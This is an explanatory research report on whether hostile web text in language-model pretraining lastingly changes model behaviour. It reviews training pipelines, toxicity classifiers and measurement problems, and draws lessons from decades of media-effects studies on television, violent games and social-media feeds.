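# Does pretraining on hostile online text lastingly change how language models behave?

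## How models are trained, and what counts as hostile text and as a disposition

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and a program generates text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The network learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the public web, which includes insults, threats and racist tirades as well as recipes and encyclopedia articles. Developers then train the network again, on far less material, until it behaves as a courteous assistant.

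People once asked whether television has lasting effects on viewers, much as this report asks whether hostile text has lasting effects on language models. Cultivation theory held that heavy viewing slowly changes how viewers see the world. Language models are easier to study in that researchers can, in principle, control all the text a model is trained on. But their behaviour is harder to classify, because a model can recognise abuse, produce it on request, refuse to produce it, or produce it unprovoked, and careless measurements conflate these.

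### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses nearly all the text. The network predicts each next token in a document, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure is the same for hostile text as for any other text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Even small models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists 4 trillion for EuroLLM-1.7B, 15 trillion for Apertus-8B and 36 trillion for Qwen3-0.6B.

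Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models whose developers publish the data and checkpoints from every stage. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the models trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, then on another 50 to 100 billion that taught them to handle long documents. The midtraining mix already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so midtraining is not sharply separated from the next stage.

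Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts tokens, but in example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 47.6 billion tokens of SFT for the version that reasons at length, 3.4 billion for the plain assistant, and about 260,000 preference pairs for DPO. The steps differ between models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain with SFT and reinforcement learning, then training a single student model to match all the specialists.

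Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected token counts for two open models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, and these show a clear imbalance.

| Tokens | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | 5.93 trillion |
| Midtraining, including long documents | 3.2 trillion | 150 billion |
| Post-training | 37.5 billion | 45 billion |
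| Post-training as share of the total | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Token counts exaggerate how much smaller post-training is than pretraining, though, because they leave out the text a model generates and trains on during reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured a full pipeline in which reinforcement learning alone took 17% of the computing, and that share is likely to grow. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for everything up to the base model and about 9 days for post-training, including some time spent repeating runs with different settings. Post-training is therefore perhaps a sixth of the work of training, even though it uses under one percent of the dataset tokens.

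A small amount of training can still change behaviour a great deal. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training only brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this vague idea precise by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it can use the model's weights. With a pretrained model, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching a base model's best performance usually took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. The study tested school mathematics, translation and following formatting instructions, and did not test hostility directly. But if hostile behaviour works the same way, post-training could change it while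 leaving most of the model as it was, which is a reason to take seriously the idea that post-training covers up hostile tendencies.

### Finding hostile text

Hostile text insults, threatens, demeans or rages at people. Nobody can read a trillion tokens to find it, so researchers use proxies.

The crudest way to identify hostile text is by its source, so that everything from a forum with a vicious reputation counts as hostile. But even such a forum has threads about films and computer parts, and its text differs from Wikipedia's in slang, sentence length and spelling as well as in hostility. If a model trained on the forum behaves oddly, any of these differences could be the cause, so a good experiment needs a control corpus of the same size and, ideally, the same style.

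Filtering text with word lists takes little compute but is imprecise. C4 and FineWeb, two widely used cleaned web corpora, exclude pages that contain words from a public list of obscenities. Such a list removes a good deal of sex education material and misses contempt expressed without obscenities.

Classifiers do better. These are small models that learn from human-labeled texts to score new text for toxicity. For most of the past decade the standard one was Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to grade language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after 31 December 2026, after which nobody can rescore old results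 with it.

Perspective, which the older studies rely on, makes several kinds of error. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it meets either part of that definition. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without accounting for the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation. It can therefore rate a rebuttal as hateful because it quotes a slur, or miss hostility that begins halfway down a long page. Hartmann and colleagues also gather evidence that it over-flags African-American English and harmless mentions of being gay, and that it misses implicit hate. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

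Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read it as a probability in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that the calibration assumed a set of texts in which half are toxic. In such a set, a text scoring 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic, or odds of 7 to 3. If only one text in a hundred were toxic and nothing else changed, the odds for a text with that score would be 99 times lower, which is a chance of about 2%.

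Jigsaw also retrained Perspective API without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in 2023, roughly 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Two toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ only because the tool changed.

Studies are least reliable on this question when they use the same classifier to filter the training text and to score the trained model's outputs. Any hostility the classifier misses stays in the corpus, and the classifier then misses the same kind of hostility in the outputs, so the filter looks more effective than it was.

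### How much of it there is

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4 Omni label three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl (the raw crawl behind most corpora), C4 and FineWeb. They counted 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages. Most of the toxic pages were pornography, advice on extreme dieting, guides to illegal activity and similar material. Hate and violence made up only 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of each cleaned corpus, so the word lists did not visibly reduce it.

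On 491 pages that experts had judged, the labeling method caught 61% of the hateful or violent ones, and 73% of the pages it flagged in that category were flagged correctly. Harmful pages were more common in this set than in an ordinary crawl, where false alarms probably make up a larger share of the flagged pages. A few pages in a thousand is the right order of magnitude, but the data don't support a much more precise estimate.

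Even a small share of a pretraining corpus can be a lot of text. If 0.3% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's were hostile, that would be about 18 billion tokens, compared with 45 billion in all of post-training.

The measured share of hostile text also depends on the unit counted. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted sentences instead of pages and used different classifiers. In a corpus of about 100 million words, much of it subtitles, children's books and speech addressed to children, they found 3.12% of sentences toxic and 0.55% hateful. The rates were lower, at 0.95% and 0.34%, in a rebuilt version of the Wikipedia-and-books corpus used to train BERT, an early language model.

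Emotionally charged text is a wider category, and much of it is not hostile. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, classified ten million documents from RefinedWeb, another web corpus, and found that most were neutral or happy, while a minority expressed stronger emotions. They gave each document the label of the passage classified with the highest confidence, so one angry paragraph could mark a long page as angry. People also disagree about such labels, which makes any claim about the effect of "emotional" training data less precise. When three annotators judged whether a passage expressed a given emotion, they were unanimous 63% of the time on average, 71% for anger and 25% for sarcasm.

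### Knowledge and disposition

Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages from what they call topical ones, such as a history of riots or a report on an extremist group. Among pages about hate and violence, topical ones outnumber toxic ones by six to one in Common Crawl and by more than nine to one in C4 and FineWeb. A model could therefore learn much about hatred from pages that describe or condemn it.

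Knowledge of hostile text is useful. A model that moderates a forum must recognise abuse well, and it may do so without ever writing any. A disposition is a tendency that appears across many prompts without anyone asking for it. A model that writes an insult when a user requests one shows knowledge and compliance. It shows a disposition if it repeatedly gives sneering replies to ordinary requests, such as for help with a spreadsheet, a recipe or a train timetable.

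Imitation and disposition are hard to tell apart in base models, because these models are trained to continue a text in kind. In a test called HAVOC, Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of 10,376 web snippets and labelled the continuations. These were hateful or violent in about 65% of cases after a toxic opening and about 1% after a harmless one. The 65% mostly reflects competent imitation, so a better test for a hostile disposition is whether the 1% changes when the training text does.

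### The instruments

Prompted continuation is the oldest of the common tests. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A model completes the first half 25 times, and Perspective scores each completion for toxicity. The test produces two measures, the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or above. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 scored 0.52 and 0.50.

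Half of all innocent prompts led to toxicity, but the test scores each prompt by the worst of its 25 completions. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per completion would produce this result, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 0.5. The measure is useful to a developer worried about rare, serious failures, but it is a poor guide to how a model usually talks. Perspective, which graded the text, also agreed with the researchers' own judgements less often on GPT-2 passages (80 of 100) than on web documents (88 of 100).

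In an early experiment on exposure from the same work, Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 further pretraining on either toxic or non-toxic documents, from a pool of about 150,000. Without a prompt, the original model produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries 33% of the time, compared with 93% after training on the toxic documents and 9% after training on the non-toxic ones. Undiluted text at the end of training can therefore change how often a model produces toxic text. The experiment did not test whether a few toxic pages in a thousand, seen early in training, have a similar effect.

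ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset of machine-written statements about thirteen minority groups, covers prejudice expressed without slurs, which Perspective tends to miss. Some researchers have a model continue the statements to test what it writes. Others ask it whether a statement is hateful to test whether it recognizes hate, and a model trained on more hostile text might well score better on that test.

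Refusal benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model declines. Some also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse everything. These tests measure which requests a model declines, so a model could pass them all and still be curt and contemptuous with ordinary users.

Personality questionnaires are the measure closest in form to what psychologists use with people. TRAIT (2024) has about 8,000 multiple-choice items covering the five standard personality dimensions and three darker ones (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). It presents the items as concrete situations because models answer bare statements such as "I am often rude" inconsistently. Even so, a model's answers can change with the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. Personality inventories are also common on the web, so a model may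 have seen similar items and their scoring keys in training. Post-training teaches models to give agreeable answers, and this agreeableness may appear only on questionnaires. Finally, psychologists validated the original scales on humans, whose answers correlate with their behavior to a known degree, and that link has to be established separately for models. A shift on TRAIT is therefore a reason to check whether the model's behavior in conversation has changed too.

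### How large is an effect?

This report often uses the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, and its square, which is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Gehman and colleagues found r = −0.08 between the toxicity of the first and second halves of their 100,000 sentences. A sample that large leaves no statistical doubt that the correlation exists, but it is weak, accounting for only 0.6% of the variation.

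The standardised difference compares two groups. Subtract one mean from the other and divide by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). Hedges' g is this figure with a small correction, a factor of roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N subjects in total, which takes off 2% when N is 40 and next to nothing when N is large. For two groups of equal size, the conversion from r is

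g ≈ 2r / √(1 − r²).

A correlation of r = 0.10, which is common in research on media, converts to g ≈ 0.20 / √0.99, or about 0.2. Since r² is 0.01, exposure accounts for 1% of the variation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the exposed group outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The same arithmetic works for the GPT-2 experiment. On non-toxic prompts, the average worst score rose from 0.51 to 0.69 after training on the toxic documents, with a spread of about 0.225, which gives a standardised difference of 0.8 and an r of about 0.37. The 0.8 is relative to the spread among prompts given to one network, whereas the 0.2 for viewers is relative to the spread among people, so the two figures do not show that models are four times as impressionable as people. Using thousands of prompts also does not make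 up for having only one training run in each condition, since two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

### Three tests of durability

Suppose a model trained on hostile text does behave worse than its control. How would anyone know whether the tendency lasts?

One test of whether a change in behavior is lasting is whether it survives ordinary post-training (supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning) with no special treatment for hostility. The model exposed to hostile text and the control model must go through the same steps, and the test measures the difference in behavior that remains between them.

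If no difference remains, a further test is whether the tendency returns after later training that does not aim at it. For example, a company might fine-tune the assistant on its invoices and find that it becomes rude to customers. Later training can make any assistant less polite, so a relapse is evidence that the hostile text had a lasting effect only if the exposed model relapses further or faster than the control model.

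The remaining test is to look inside a model whose outputs seem clean. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept in the model's internal activations. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to those activations and checking whether the behaviour returns. Work on social bias shows why this is necessary. Iterative nullspace projection involves training a linear classifier to detect, for example, gender in a model's activations, erasing the direction the classifier used, and repeating until linear classifiers fail. Trhlik and colleagues point out that more flexible probes can often still recover the information.

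This last test can confuse knowledge of insults with a disposition to produce them. Any model that can recognise an insult must represent insults somehow, so a successful probe for "toxicity" is only weak evidence of a disposition, and steering may produce abuse even in a model with no tendency towards it. To count as evidence, a trace must either be absent from the control model or take noticeably less steering to turn into behaviour than it does in the control.

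Removal is a change after which the tendency no longer appears in the model's outputs, does not return with further training, and leaves no usable trace inside the model. Masking is a change that stops the tendency from appearing but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Masking is easier to establish, because a single properly controlled relapse is enough to demonstrate it. The evidence for removal is that searches for the tendency found nothing, so it is only as good as those searches.

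## What research on media audiences found about exposure and effect size

Before cultivation theory, most television research looked for a change in attitude or behaviour after a particular message or genre, as the encyclopedia entry *Audience Research* explains. George Gerbner and Larry Gross, of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 1976 that this approach missed the main effect. They thought researchers should study total viewing, because television tells much the same stories in every genre and people watch it for hours a day from infancy. Their theory predicted that heavy viewers would picture the real world as more like the world on the screen than light viewers do.

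Pretraining raises a similar question, since hostile pages are also a small but steady part of the enormous amount of text a model is trained on. Audience researchers have argued about the effects of such exposure for fifty years, and much of what they have learned is about how easily a study's design can produce or hide an effect.

### Cultivation theory and its critics

*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes the method's two halves. Coders first record what television shows. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed or suffered violence, while official US figures gave 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. Interviewers then ask questions in which one answer is closer to what television shows. For example, they ask whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in any given week is about one in ten (the "television answer")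 or about one in a hundred. The researchers sort respondents into light viewers (under two hours a day), medium viewers (two to four) and heavy viewers (over four), and compare how often each group gives the television answer.

In *Cultivation Theory and Research*, a critical review of these methods, Potter (1994) distinguishes two kinds of outcome. First-order effects are changes in estimates of fact, such as the crime rate or the number of police officers. Second-order effects are changes in attitudes, feelings and values, such as mistrust of strangers. The two kinds of outcome can be only weakly related. In one study Potter describes, people rated sixteen crimes by how much they feared each and how likely they thought it was to happen to them. Almost 80% of the variation in fear was unrelated to the estimated likelihood. Learning something false about the world is therefore weak evidence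 that a viewer's outlook has changed, and a language model's knowledge is similarly weak evidence of its disposition.

The best-known second-order measure is the Mean World index, which combines three questions about whether most people are fair, helpful and trustworthy. In American national surveys, Gerbner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between hours of viewing and mistrust. A small correlation remained when they controlled for several background characteristics at the same time.

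That average combined opposite patterns. Among white respondents, heavier viewing was associated with more mistrust. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful to begin with, and among them heavier viewing was associated with slightly less mistrust (r = −0.10). Gerbner and colleagues called this mainstreaming, meaning that heavy viewing draws groups with different outlooks towards a common one. They also proposed resonance, in which television has a stronger effect on people whose lives resemble what it shows, such as residents of high-crime neighbourhoods who watch crime dramas.

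Mainstreaming predicts that heavy viewing narrows the differences between groups, and resonance predicts that it can widen them. Both ideas are plausible, but unless researchers say beforehand which groups should show which pattern, most sets of subgroup results will fit one or the other.

The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the same national surveys in 1980 and 1981 and reached a very different conclusion. He looked separately at people who watched no television and people who watched eight or more hours a day. The non-viewers were more fearful and alienated than light viewers, and the most extreme viewers were less so than heavy viewers, so the theory failed at both ends of the scale. When he controlled for several background characteristics at once, most of the remaining association disappeared.

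Gerbner's team replied that non-viewers and extreme viewers were small and unusual groups, and that a near-zero average could hide real effects running in opposite directions. The point about averages is fair, but the team conceded a lot by making it. In its 1980 report, the team had already accepted that the overall link between viewing and alienation "seems to disappear" when several factors are controlled for at once, and had defended the link only within subgroups such as people with some college education.

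Hirsch also objected that the cutoff between light and heavy viewing kept changing. Potter notes that heavy viewing began at six hours a day in one 1978 article, while other researchers used four or three. Gerbner's team answered that "light" and "heavy" are relative terms that depend on the sample. Potter thinks this doesn't address the problem. If the relationship between viewing and belief is not a straight line, changing the cutoff can create or remove a difference between the groups, so researchers should report several cutoffs or plot the whole curve. The same warning applies to researchers who count a model's output as toxic when a classifier scores it at 0.5 or above.

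Cultivation studies also measured viewing poorly. According to Potter, every one up to 1994 relied on what people said they watched, without observing them. When two researchers compared viewing diaries with people's ratings of how often they watched each genre, the two measures correlated at 0.46 for cartoons and poorly for every other genre.

Something else may also cause both the viewing and the belief. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed four areas of Toronto in 1979, chosen for high or low crime in the city and the suburbs. Heavy viewers were more afraid of crime overall, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for where people lived. People in dangerous areas had good reason both to be afraid and to stay home in the evening and watch television. An association remained in the high-crime part of the city, and Gerbner's team later cited this kind of result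 as an example of resonance.

### Does a correlation of 0.1 matter?

Despite these disputes, the average correlation has changed little. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation research and found a correlation of about 0.09. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples of social media users and found a correlation of 0.123. For television, the same team pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 samples, going back to the 1970s, and found a correlation of 0.107, which accounts for about 1.1% of the variation in beliefs.

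Supporters have several reasons to think this understates the effect. One is that random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero. The observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The Mean World index has a reliability of 0.68. If self-reported viewing had a reliability of 0.5 (an assumption, for illustration), the observed 0.12 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.12 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.21. But if anxious people overestimate how much they watch, the error is not random and inflates the correlation.

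Gerbner argued that comparing heavy and light viewers misses any effect television has had on everyone. In a country where nearly everyone watches, even light viewers have absorbed television's stories, and there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

Small shifts in an average can also have large effects at the extremes. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and exposure moves the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations, which is equivalent to r = 0.1. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. This matters for rare outbursts from a widely used chatbot, provided that the whole curve moves.

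The main objection is that correlations this size can easily arise between unrelated variables. In 2021, Christopher Ferguson and Moritz Heene used large surveys of young people to correlate delinquency and conduct problems with variables that had no sensible connection to either. Some of these correlations approached or exceeded 0.10, and Ferguson and Heene recommended against treating anything smaller as support for a hypothesis.

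The stability of the pooled result can be interpreted in two ways. Defenders of the effect think it was robust enough to survive cable, streaming and the decline of the three American networks. A sceptic would expect a real effect of content to change as content changed, and would suspect that the stable result comes from some lasting difference between heavy and light users. The meta-analyses don't settle this. In the television studies, total viewing predicted beliefs better than the viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected, but in the social media studies, Hermann and colleagues found stronger effects for particular kinds of content than for general use.

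In a survey, ordinary confounding can produce a correlation of about 0.1, and adding a hundred thousand respondents would only make the estimate of that confounded figure more precise. In a randomised experiment with a good control, the same correlation would be evidence of a real effect, and people could then argue about whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

### Violent games and the analyst's choices

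Experiments remove that kind of confounding, but researchers can still disagree widely about the size of an effect, as they have over violent video games. In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled 136 papers covering about 130,000 people and found a correlation of roughly 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. In 2015, Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.06. Anderson's correlation accounts for about ten times as much of the variation in aggressive behaviour as Ferguson's.

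Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as good evidence. In a typical laboratory experiment, students play a violent or a peaceful game for about 15 minutes, then choose how loud a blast of noise to inflict on a usually fictitious opponent. Anderson treats this as a valid measure of aggression. Ferguson doubts that it has much to do with violence outside the laboratory, and prefers estimates that adjust for things like sex, family background and earlier aggression.

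Researchers have scored the noise test in well over a hundred ways, using the first blast, the average volume, the duration, the number of very loud blasts or some combination. Malte Elson and colleagues showed in 2014 that the choice of score can determine whether the same data show an effect. Selective publication makes this worse. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's collection in 2017 and found that the experimental effect on aggressive behaviour became very small after correction for publication bias. The correction affected survey correlations less, but these are the most open to confounding.

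Longer studies have narrowed the range of estimates, but researchers still disagree. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Playing violent video games predicted later physical aggression with a standardised effect of about 0.11, or 0.08 after further controls. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tried to remove the analyst's discretion. They fixed their analysis in advance, used official age ratings to judge how violent each game was, and had carers rate the aggression of about a thousand British teenagers. They found no association between playing violent games and aggression.

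A 2019 study by Simone Kühn and colleagues came closest to testing lasting change directly. They assigned fewer than a hundred adults to spend two months playing Grand Theft Auto V daily, playing the peaceful game The Sims 3 daily, or playing no game. They found no meaningful difference in aggression at the end or two months later. The sample was too small to rule out an effect of 0.1, but the design was strong because it compared a violent game with another game, lasted months rather than hours, and measured aggression again after the exposure ended.

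Specification-curve analysis is another way to deal with the analyst's freedom to choose among methods. Researchers list every defensible way to measure the exposure, measure the outcome and choose controls, run all the combinations (or a large sample of them), and plot the results in order of size. They then compare the curve with curves from data shuffled to remove any real association. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied this method to three surveys covering more than 355,000 adolescents. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Its negative association with well-being was slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes and weaker than that of wearing glasses.

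Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues objected that the analysis combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, which could dilute a larger association between heavy social media use and low well-being in girls. The results of a specification curve do depend on the variables and analyses included, and running more analyses can't remove confounding by variables missing from the survey. But the method stops researchers from choosing the one analysis that suits them. Studies of language models leave at least as much room for such choices, because they can use many different benchmarks, thresholds and prompts.

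### Changing what people see in their feeds

Social media let researchers randomly vary what people saw in ordinary life. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment of this kind on 689,003 Facebook users, which ran for one week in January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list. For some users, each negative post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. For others, the same applied to positive posts.

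Each condition had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%, so removing a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts as removing a tenth of the negative ones. Without these controls, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of less emotion from the effect of a shorter feed.

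When Facebook showed people fewer negative posts, the share of negative words in what they wrote fell by 0.07 percentage points, or about one word in 1,400 (a standardised difference of 0.02). The share of positive words rose slightly, with a difference of 0.008. Hiding positive posts had the opposite effects, of similar size. (For one of these comparisons the paper gives a difference of 0.001, but its own test statistic implies about 0.01.) *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the researchers' argument that even 0.001 is "not negligible" at Facebook's scale. That may be true of the total number of negative words on Facebook, but it tells us little about any particular user. Word counts are also a doubtful measure of mood, and here they closely resemble the exposure, since people who read fewer negative words wrote fewer of them.

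The experiment is better known for the ethical concerns it raised. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the editor of the journal that published the experiment, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Exposure experiments on language models are easier to run, partly because they don't require the model's consent.

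Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied hostility more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, whose final version appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. These made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

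After three days of ordinary feeds, the extension changed the treated groups' feeds for a week. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control, and another saw 23% more. The day after the experiment, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The group that saw less hostility was 2.11 degrees warmer than its control (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and the group that saw more was 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

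A 91% cut in hostile political posts and a 23% increase had effects of nearly the same size, which is odd if the effect is proportional to the dose. However, the intervals are wide, and the two groups' posts differed because the added ones came from the participant's own political side. The controls kept their ordinary feeds, so hiding or adding hostile political posts changed the amount of politics participants saw as well as the hostility. A tighter control would have added or removed the same number of calm political posts.

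The mood effects seem to have been brief. In surveys inside the feed, anger was about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale in one group and 5 points higher in the other, but a survey after the experiment found no reliable difference. The later survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, so it may have been less sensitive. The researchers did not test whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond the following day.

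Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either their ordinary feeds or one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The rankings promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, or added material such as news from credible outlets. Together, they reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. The team found no effect on empathy across party lines or on support for partisan violence.

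The study's closest test of hostile content compared two of the rankings. Promoting constructive posts alone had no statistically significant effect, while promoting them and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. The two results did not differ significantly from each other, so they give little support for removing hostile text. All five rankings pointed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be. The five groups shared one control group, and an unusual control group would shift all five comparisons together.

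| Experiment | People | Exposure changed for | Main effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 689,003 | 1 week | 0.02 standard deviations in emotional words | During exposure |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 to 2.5 degrees in warmth to the other party | Next day |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations in partisan hostility | During exposure |

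Stray and colleagues cite large experiments with Meta in which limiting reshared posts, showing fewer like-minded sources, removing political advertising or restoring chronological order did not change polarisation. These changes altered hostility only indirectly, so the results don't contradict the X experiment. They suggest that broadly changing what people see may achieve little unless it changes the particular content that matters.

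These studies give little support to Gerbner's idea of slow accumulation. Six months of treatment did not produce a larger shift than one week on X, although the treatments differed and Stray's extension did not work on phones. In survey experiments with partisan news, some opinion shifts lasted at least a week after a single article or clip, but the researchers concluded that measuring how repeated exposures add up would take more participants than anyone could realistically recruit. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce partisan hostility and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. The best-supported effects on people are small and had often disappeared when researchers checked for them later.

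### Standards for judging studies of models

These disputes suggest that experiments on language models should measure the dose of hostile text. Cultivation researchers had to trust people's memories of what they watched, but someone training a model can count the hostile tokens. A classifier will mislabel some text, but its count is still far better than a questionnaire. Experiments should also test several doses, because comparing only "none" with "a lot" can't show whether the effect at a few pages in a thousand is large, tiny or absent.

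Researchers should choose the control corpus as carefully as the hostile one. Kramer's team matched the amount of text removed in its control condition, but Piccardi's team did not separate hostility from politics. Comparing a model trained on an angry forum with one trained on Wikipedia would isolate hostility even less well. If researchers remove hostile pages from a corpus, they should either replace them with an equal number of tokens of similar but civil text or remove the same amount at random from the control.

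Researchers need to repeat the training run itself, because testing one model with more prompts can't replace training more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between people, they need about 400 in each group (16 / 0.2²). Nobody will pretrain 400 large models per condition, but a handful may be enough, because models trained on the same data probably differ from each other much less than people do. Researchers can only find out by training several and reporting the spread. Replication by another team also matters, given how much Anderson's and Ferguson's conclusions differed.

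Researchers should also measure an outcome that differs from the exposure. The GPT-2 experiment trained a model on toxic text and then looked for toxic text, which came close to just checking that the training worked. It would be stronger evidence if a model made unfair decisions about job applicants after training on hostile text unrelated to hiring. Researchers should name these outcomes in advance, and either report the results under every reasonable scoring method or choose one method before seeing the results. Otherwise they could pick the scoring method that gives the result they want, which was the problem with the noise test.

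Finally, researchers have to measure the effect again some time after the exposure ends. Most of the audience studies stopped measuring on the last day of treatment or the day after, so they can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing mood. For models, the durability tests described earlier provide this later measurement.

### Where the analogy fails

Researchers have been quick to borrow terms from this literature, including "brain rot" for what happens to models trained on junk posts. But viewers and models learn in very different ways, and some of those differences affect how to interpret a result.

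A person can watch a murder on television, disapprove of it and become no more likely to commit one. But a model is optimised to reproduce its training text, including the insults, so some imitation is certain. An effect far larger than 0.1 on hostile prompts would not be surprising.

The same fact gives a reason to expect less spillover elsewhere. A perfect predictor would learn that angry threads continue angrily and that recipes don't, so training on more angry threads wouldn't change the recipes it writes. Real models are imperfect predictors, and only experiments on them, not studies of human audiences, can establish how well they keep these contexts apart.

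Models also don't choose their training text. The hardest problem in audience surveys is that fearful people may stay in and watch television, or aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games. With models, researchers can assign a corpus at random, and they can train a model on almost no hostile text, which gives them the unexposed group that Gerbner lacked. Outside such experiments, comparing two companies' finished models has the same problems as a survey, because the models differ in hundreds of ways besides the hostile text in their training data.

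People also forget, their moods pass, and they talk to friends who disagree with what they saw, whereas a saved model stays the same until someone trains it again. The two-week fade that Holliday and colleagues found therefore has no direct counterpart in models, and a tendency that persists in a stored model for a year is no evidence of durability. The useful measure of durability is how much further training, and of what kind, it takes to remove the tendency.

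Developers also deliberately retrain models to be polite. None of the audience studies intensively trained viewers of violent television to behave politely and then tested whether the television still affected them. This literature therefore can't help determine whether retraining removes the effects of hostile text or only masks them.

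## Experiments that add or remove hostile text in pretraining from the start

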